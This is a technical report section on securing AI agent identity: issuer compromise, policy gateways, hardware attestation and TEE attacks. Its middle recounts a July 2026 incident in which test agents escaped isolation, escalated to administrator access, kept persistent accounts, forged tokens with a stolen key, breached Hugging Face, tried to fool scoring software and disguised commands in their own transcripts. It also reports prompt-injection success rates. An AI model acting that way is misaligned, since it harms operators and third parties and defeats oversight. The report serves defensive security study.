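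A payments service cannot detect a forged certificate by inspecting it, because the signature is genuine. The company might find one by comparing the certificates in use with the server's records. The server's audit log could help, but it is off by default, and an intruder on the server could alter a log stored there.

To recover from a compromised issuer, the company has to replace the signing key as well as individual credentials. SPIFFE's reference gives commands for most of the steps:

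1. The company removes the intruder from the server or builds a new one. Otherwise the intruder can use the replacement key as well.
2. An administrator prepares a new signing key, and SPIRE adds the matching public certificate to the trust bundle.
3. The administrator activates the new key, and programs obtain new certificates.
4. The administrator marks the old key as tainted and then revokes it, which removes it from the trust bundle.

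After the last step, services that have received the new bundle reject everything signed with the old key, so any legitimate program that has not yet renewed its certificate loses access. The company also has to check the registration entries, because a program that the intruder had registered would get certificates signed with the new key.

### The policy gateway

A policy gateway may hold policies and credentials for many agents, so an intruder who takes it over gains far more than one agent's authority.

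An intruder who fully controls the gateway host could approve any payment, attach the real credential and record that the manager had asked for it. Kodathala accepts that such a compromise defeats the design, and assumes that the host and its master encryption key are trustworthy. Ali and colleagues likewise assume that the adversary does not control the host's operating system, the key-management service or the authority that makes the decisions. Neither study measured how well a gateway withstands a direct attack.

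A gateway should be easier to defend than an agent. It doesn't need a model or a command line, and it can compare the text of a tool call with fixed rules without treating it as instructions. But it still receives input from compromised machines, and a single flaw could affect every agent that depends on it.

Kodathala's gateway links its log entries in a chain by giving each entry a hash that also depends on the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. However, an intruder who rewrites the entire log can produce a new chain that looks correct, and the company can detect this only if it has kept a recent hash somewhere else.

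The payments service can add another check by keeping its own list of approved accounts. It would then refuse a payment to a new account even if an intruder on the gateway had approved it. Recovery means replacing every credential and user key on the gateway, and restoring the policies from a copy that the intruder could not change.

### Which identity anchors survive

The table compares identity in the model's context, a certificate issued to the runtime, and a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway is assumed to hold the payment credential and a list of approved accounts.

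| What the intruder controls | Identity in the model's context | Certificate issued to the runtime | Separate gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an email that the model reads | The model may believe a false claim | Still identifies the runtime correctly | Refuses payments to unlisted accounts |
| The agent process | The intruder can rewrite it | The intruder can use it | Still refuses them |
| The container or user account | The intruder can rewrite it | Any program that matches the selectors can use it | Still refuses them |
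| The node | The intruder can rewrite it for every agent there | The intruder can get the identity of every program assigned to the node | Still refuses them, but may accept false calls from several agents |
| The identity issuer | No direct effect | The intruder can forge any identity in the trust domain | Still refuses them, but may accept a false caller |
| The gateway | No direct effect | Still identifies the runtime correctly | The intruder can approve anything |

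The gateway survives longer than the other two because it runs on a different machine. It would lose this advantage if the company ran it on the agent's node to save money.

The gateway also protects only against what its rules cover. An intruder on the node could still read every invoice and send false information to suppliers through permitted tools. The intruder could also inflate a payment to an approved supplier, if that supplier was an accomplice.

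### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment. They compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and took control of some of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report describes failures at nearly every level, from shared credentials in the agents' containers to a stolen signing key.

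The tests ran with some of the usual safeguards turned off to show the models' full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for them. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, and agents used it to leave messages for one another without exploiting a security flaw. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential, and one created a lasting user account for itself.

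OpenAI took that Artifactory deployment offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began reaching the internet through a different flaw in the same service. Revoking the old credentials could not prevent this, because the new route did not depend on them.

#### Reaching Hugging Face's clusters

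The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 production workers, which are programs that process datasets.

One agent obtained temporary credentials for the node a worker was running on. The credentials let it read information about that node and its own workload, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. Another agent got around such limits by using a worker's token to read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access-management tool. That secret gave it administrator-level permission to view a whole cluster. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker to administrator and host-level access across several clusters.

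#### The signing key

On 13 July, agents took control of Artifactory and obtained the key that signs its administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all of which earlier activity had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They created a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

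OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to leave hidden software on the system, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. Shorter token lifetimes would not have helped, because anyone with a copy of the key could replace an expired token as long as Artifactory trusted that key.

On the same day, agents in a separate run gained full control of the machine hosting an Artifactory container. OpenAI reports that agents also gained administrator access to its cloud Kubernetes service and obtained tokens for the systems that manage its secrets and cloud identities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

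#### What caused it

OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to solve the test tasks, so this was not prompt injection by an outsider. The agents used shared or exposed credentials together with software flaws to gain access to hosts, then used that access to obtain more credentials.

Text from other agents had a large influence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the scoring software. Agents that came across the board often adopted plans written by other agents, not by an outside attacker.

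METR also found that the records of the agents' actions were not entirely reliable. Some agents worked out how to make a different command appear in place of the one they had run. They succeeded at least once in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. A company that relies only on an agent's own transcript could therefore misread what happened.

METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and did not investigate the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so most of the detail about 19 July comes from OpenAI's account of its own failure. Because the models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products, the incident shows what capable agents can do with weak isolation, but not how often agents in ordinary use would try it.

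#### Detection and cleanup

On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls connected with Artifactory's roles, and this alert led OpenAI to act. The agents' forged token would have passed a signature check, so the pattern of activity was more useful evidence. Earlier warnings included one on 27 June, when a tool detected suspicious network activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

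On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same attack.

Revoking credentials was only a small part of OpenAI's cleanup. Staff removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

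## Hardware attestation and its limits

An intruder who controls a machine's kernel can read the memory of every program on it, including any private keys stored there. Some hardware restricts what the kernel can reach, so part of an agent's identity can stay secure even if the host is compromised. A security chip protects keys, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects the running code that uses them.

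### Protecting keys and protecting code

The most common security chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), though some processors provide its functions in firmware. It stores private keys and can also record hashes of the software that loads as the computer starts, then later sign that record for a remote party.

The agent's runtime stays in ordinary memory, so an attacker who controls the kernel can still have the chip sign false requests. The chips can also have flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reports one that could let a local attacker read data stored in a TPM, and AMD believes it affects its own firmware TPMs.

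With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory of a protected area and stops outside software from reading or changing it. Phones already use TEEs to check fingerprints and protect keys (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). On servers, Intel SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM, from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host.

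Suppose an intruder controls the operating system or hypervisor outside the protected area, and the hardware works as designed.

| Where the accounts assistant's private key is | Can the intruder copy the key? | Can the intruder get a false payment signed? | Can the intruder read the suppliers' emails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a security chip | No | Yes | Yes |
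| In a confidential VM, with the runtime | No | No | No |

The last row holds only if the intruder is outside the confidential VM. The VM contains its own operating system, so someone who gains administrator access within it is already inside the protected boundary. A company that rents a confidential VM as a Kubernetes node gains protection from the cloud provider and from anyone who breaks into the provider's hypervisor. But Unit 42's method of collecting every identity on a node works from inside the node, so it should still work. The company would do better to put the credential broker in a small, separate confidential VM, away from an agent that can run commands.

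*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of this technology for agents, describes the malicious infrastructure operator as the main adversary the technology is designed to defeat. The survey lists prompt injection among the threats it does not prevent.

### Remote attestation step by step

A remote service cannot see whether a program is in a confidential VM, so it needs evidence. Remote attestation provides this evidence in the form of a report that the hardware signs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) gives the IETF's names for the parties: the attester produces evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. If the accounts assistant ran in an AMD confidential VM, the process could go like this:

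1. The company builds a VM image containing the runtime and calculates the measurement that the hardware should produce for it. A measurement is a hash of the code and data. The company adds this value to the verifier's approved list.
2. The host loads the image. A security processor, separate from the main processor cores, measures the image as the VM starts.
3. The runtime creates a key pair inside the VM and asks the verifier for a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
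4. The runtime sends the security processor a hash of the challenge and its public key. The security processor returns a signed report that includes this hash, the VM's measurement and configuration, and the versions of the machine's firmware.
5. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to AMD's root key. It also checks that the report answers the challenge it has just sent, and that the measurement, configuration and firmware versions are on the approved list.
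6. Only then does the verifier release the payment credential, encrypted so that only the runtime's private key can open it. Alternatively, it can have the company's identity issuer sign a certificate for the runtime's public key.

If an intruder on the host alters the image before it starts, the measurement changes and the verifier does not release the credential. Replaying an old report fails because it contains the wrong challenge, and an intruder who intercepts the credential lacks the private key needed to decrypt it.

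The verifier also needs to know that the software it checked is at the other end of its connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could divert a connection so that the client checked a genuine protected server but encrypted its data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media attributes the weakness to the protocol's focus on what software a server runs instead of where the server is. An IETF working group is now using formal verification, a mathematical way of checking a design, as it writes standards in this area.

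### Models on GPUs

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A confidential VM on the main processor does not protect that memory. Forough and colleagues cite a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals, which let one customer use data left in a shared GPU to reconstruct another's conversation with a model.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It extends protection to the GPU's memory and the computations there. Existing applications can use it without modification, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) found that the system is proprietary, highly complex, and difficult for outsiders to inspect.

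The verifier then needs evidence about both the VM and the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both in one procedure, with support for NVIDIA's H100 and B200. The verifier also needs to know that the two reports describe the same computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke Intel's attestation, then presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own. This let them run GPU workloads without hardware protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

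Most companies would call a model on a provider's servers, which are outside the assistant's confidential VM. The provider would have to attest those servers separately. Otherwise, the runtime sends the emails outside the protected area whenever it calls the model, and it has to trust whatever text comes back.

An International Data Corporation survey of more than 600 IT leaders, which Forough and colleagues cite, found that 18 percent of organizations were using confidential computing in production and 57 percent were testing it. These figures cover all uses, not only agents. VentureBeat reports that 84 percent of respondents said they had difficulty validating attestation, and that the research came partly from an industry consortium that promotes the technology.

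### Prototypes that protect agents

Forough and colleagues analyzed seven systems in depth, several of them built for a single model call rather than a whole agent. They credited only two, Omega and AttestMCP, with fully protecting tool calls from tampering by an infrastructure operator. Omega runs agents in a confidential environment and makes tool access depend on attestation. Another system, CAEC, lets agents share protected memory after they attest to each other.

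None of the seven fully ensured that evidence and messages were fresh, and none fully resisted side channels, which leak data through indirect signals such as timing. Forough and colleagues conclude that some hardware components seem mature enough for specific uses, but no established framework yet combines them for agents in production.

*Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents in one confidential VM and combines measurements of the agents and other relevant parties into a single attested identity. This avoids running a separate VM for each agent, but the hardware isolates only the VM as a whole, so software has to isolate the agents from one another.

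### Agent Trust Infrastructure

An ordinary attestation report covers the runtime but may omit the model, the tools and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way for an organization to check all three before it accepts a request from another organization's agent. The agent's own organization writes the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organization compares the two. A bank could use this to refuse a request from a company's accounts assistant after someone had edited the assistant's instructions, even if its key and certificate had not changed.

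Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulated federation of organizations, using agents that handled student records. They ran each attack with five models, five wordings and three repetitions, for 75 trials per attack. They added one group of defenses at a time, and a panel of models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | Stopped before adding attestation | Stopped with attestation |
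|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace an approved tool | 81% | 100% |
| Change the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hide an instruction in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The claim that attestation stopped every model substitution and prompt change therefore rests on 75 trials of each. (The 27 percent comes from a run without defenses, in which 67 trials were usable.) These are much weaker evidence than they would be for a defense that depends on a model's judgment. The check compares values in code before the model runs, so rewording the attack or repeating the trial cannot change the result. Every substitution also used the same replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The results show that the comparison works, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who tries to deceive it.

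The experiment also used no attestation hardware. The checks ran in the same process as the agents and compared the tool's module and function names, so a malicious change that kept both names might pass. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package that uses signed reports, but the agent's own host produces those reports. They acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify a report, and they suggest using a TPM or TEE in future.

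Attestation made no difference to prompt injection, as Nguyen and Husain expected, and Ali and colleagues found the same in a simulation. The share of injections stopped varied by model, from none with two of the five models to 93 percent with another, and averaged 52 percent. All five models were small or older, so the average is a poor guide to current ones.

### An approved agent reading a malicious email

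Suppose every part of the accounts assistant is attested. The runtime is in a confidential VM, the model is on a confidential GPU, and the system prompt matches its approved hash. A supplier's email then gives new bank details, and the model generates a request to pay the new account. The hardware protects that request from tampering on its way out, just as it would a legitimate one. Forough and colleagues write that there is no way to "sign your way out" of a malicious instruction written in ordinary language.

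Protected memory may even make such an attack harder to notice, because monitoring software on the host cannot read the memory of a confidential VM. The company would have to run its monitoring inside the VM or watch the requests it sends.

Attestation also cannot show that the approved software was safe. If someone poisoned the model during training, or put a back door in the runtime before the company measured it, the hardware will still report the expected values.

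#### Changes after the measurement

AMD's attestation report contains a measurement of the VM taken when it started. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the runtime, a report requested after the attack will still show the approved measurement. The fresh challenge proves that the report is new, but the measurement may be weeks old.

The gap is wider for an agent that edits its own instructions and memory, because a measurement of the original image does not include the edits. The runtime could measure the edited files whenever it loads them, but the verifier would then have to distinguish a useful note about a supplier from one an attacker had planted, and a hash shows only that the file has changed.

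The host can also supply old data. Forough and colleagues note that, without extra protection, a TEE does not prevent rollback, in which someone restores an earlier copy of stored data. An intruder might restore last month's list of approved suppliers, including an account the company has since removed.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorized job, and looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This addresses behavior after startup, but like a delegation token, it could stop a diverted payment only if the constraints specified which account to pay.

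#### Updates and approved values

The company has to approve a new value whenever it changes a measured file, even to correct a sentence in the system prompt. Approving values for each component separately reduces this work, but the verifier can then accept combinations the company never tested. If the company is gradually updating the runtime, tools, system prompt and model, and the verifier accepts both the old and new version of each, it will accept 16 combinations (2⁴), although the company may have tested only two.

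Processor firmware changes too. In a May bulletin on its server processors, AMD (2026) included a column for the attestation values that accompany its security fixes. A company that immediately requires the new values may lock out its own assistant until the cloud provider updates the machines. If it keeps accepting the old values, an attacker can pass attestation using a machine with a known flaw.

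### Relying on the manufacturer

Hardware attestation makes the processor's manufacturer part of the identity anchor. The verifier has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip correctly, protected its signing keys, and issued certificates only for genuine chips. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends partly on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. Cryptographic methods that compute on encrypted data could avoid much of this reliance, but Forough and colleagues estimate their overhead at 100 to 10,000 times ordinary computation, which makes them too slow for large models.

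AMD tries to limit the damage from old firmware. The key that signs a chip's reports depends on both a root secret in the chip and the firmware version, so an attacker who breaks an old version should be unable to forge a report from a newer one.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they extracted the root secret and could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. Their attack required full control of the host and the ability to change its firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that the first stage of the attack is impossible on firmware with a fix from 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second stage needed no action because it depends on the first. That may be enough for a company that controls its own machines, but it is less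 reassuring when the host is the adversary, because Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can install older firmware.

### Published attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers published several other attacks in 2025 and 2026. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) covers Battering RAM. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of the physical attacks. The Hacker News reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) that Mior and Skyfall need no physical access.

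| Attack | Access required | Guarantee that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access, with under $1,000 of equipment | Genuineness of Intel SGX reports | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access | Secrecy of data in protected memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the kernel, with under $1,000 of equipment | Genuineness of Intel SGX and TDX reports; secrecy of keys in AMD confidential VMs | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
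| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host, with $159 of parts | Genuineness of Intel TDX reports; integrity of Intel and AMD confidential VMs | Researchers disclosed it in coordination with Intel and AMD |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Secrecy and integrity of AMD confidential VMs; genuineness of their reports | AMD lists a firmware fix dated August, with a further update for server makers planned for December |
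| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of data in AMD confidential VMs | AMD lists a processor fix dated August, with a further update for server makers planned for November |

Using Mior, researchers gained access to a protected VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, though they tested only one processor. They also made a malicious VM's attestation report describe a harmless VM. This undermines the main purpose of attestation, because a verifier could release the payment credential to the attacker's software. Skyfall revealed a disk-encryption key in a test VM, so an intruder could use the attack to obtain secrets without forging a report.

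AMD is fixing both flaws because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. The final updates must go through server manufacturers, so customers may wait some time for them. Until the updates are installed, a company whose cloud host is compromised cannot fully rely on SEV-SNP on the affected machines.

#### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks differently. AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, while Intel maintains its earlier position on such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this technology is supposed to protect against physical access.

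The disagreement partly reflects different uses. Chuang and colleagues explain that vendors designed server TEEs for data centers, where the operator provides physical security. But many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. Attacks that require physical access to the server are a serious problem for these customers, because the operator has that access.

The accounts assistant's company may be less concerned if it uses a large cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centers are harder to attack physically, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that TEE.fail had been used in real attacks when it was disclosed. De Meulemeester and colleagues caution that attackers could also gain access through data-center staff, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion.

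Software updates cannot remove the weakness behind TEE.fail because it comes from how the processors encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update existing processors to change this. A stronger memory-integrity setting on Intel TDX blocks some of DDRop's effects, but an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own VM.

Guarding the company's own server may not be enough either. An attacker can extract an attestation key from a processor they own and use it to sign false reports about software running elsewhere. If the company's verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, it could release the payment credential to that attacker. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the hardware is in a secure data center, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure locations. Either precaution helps, but the company then has to trust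 the data center's operator again.
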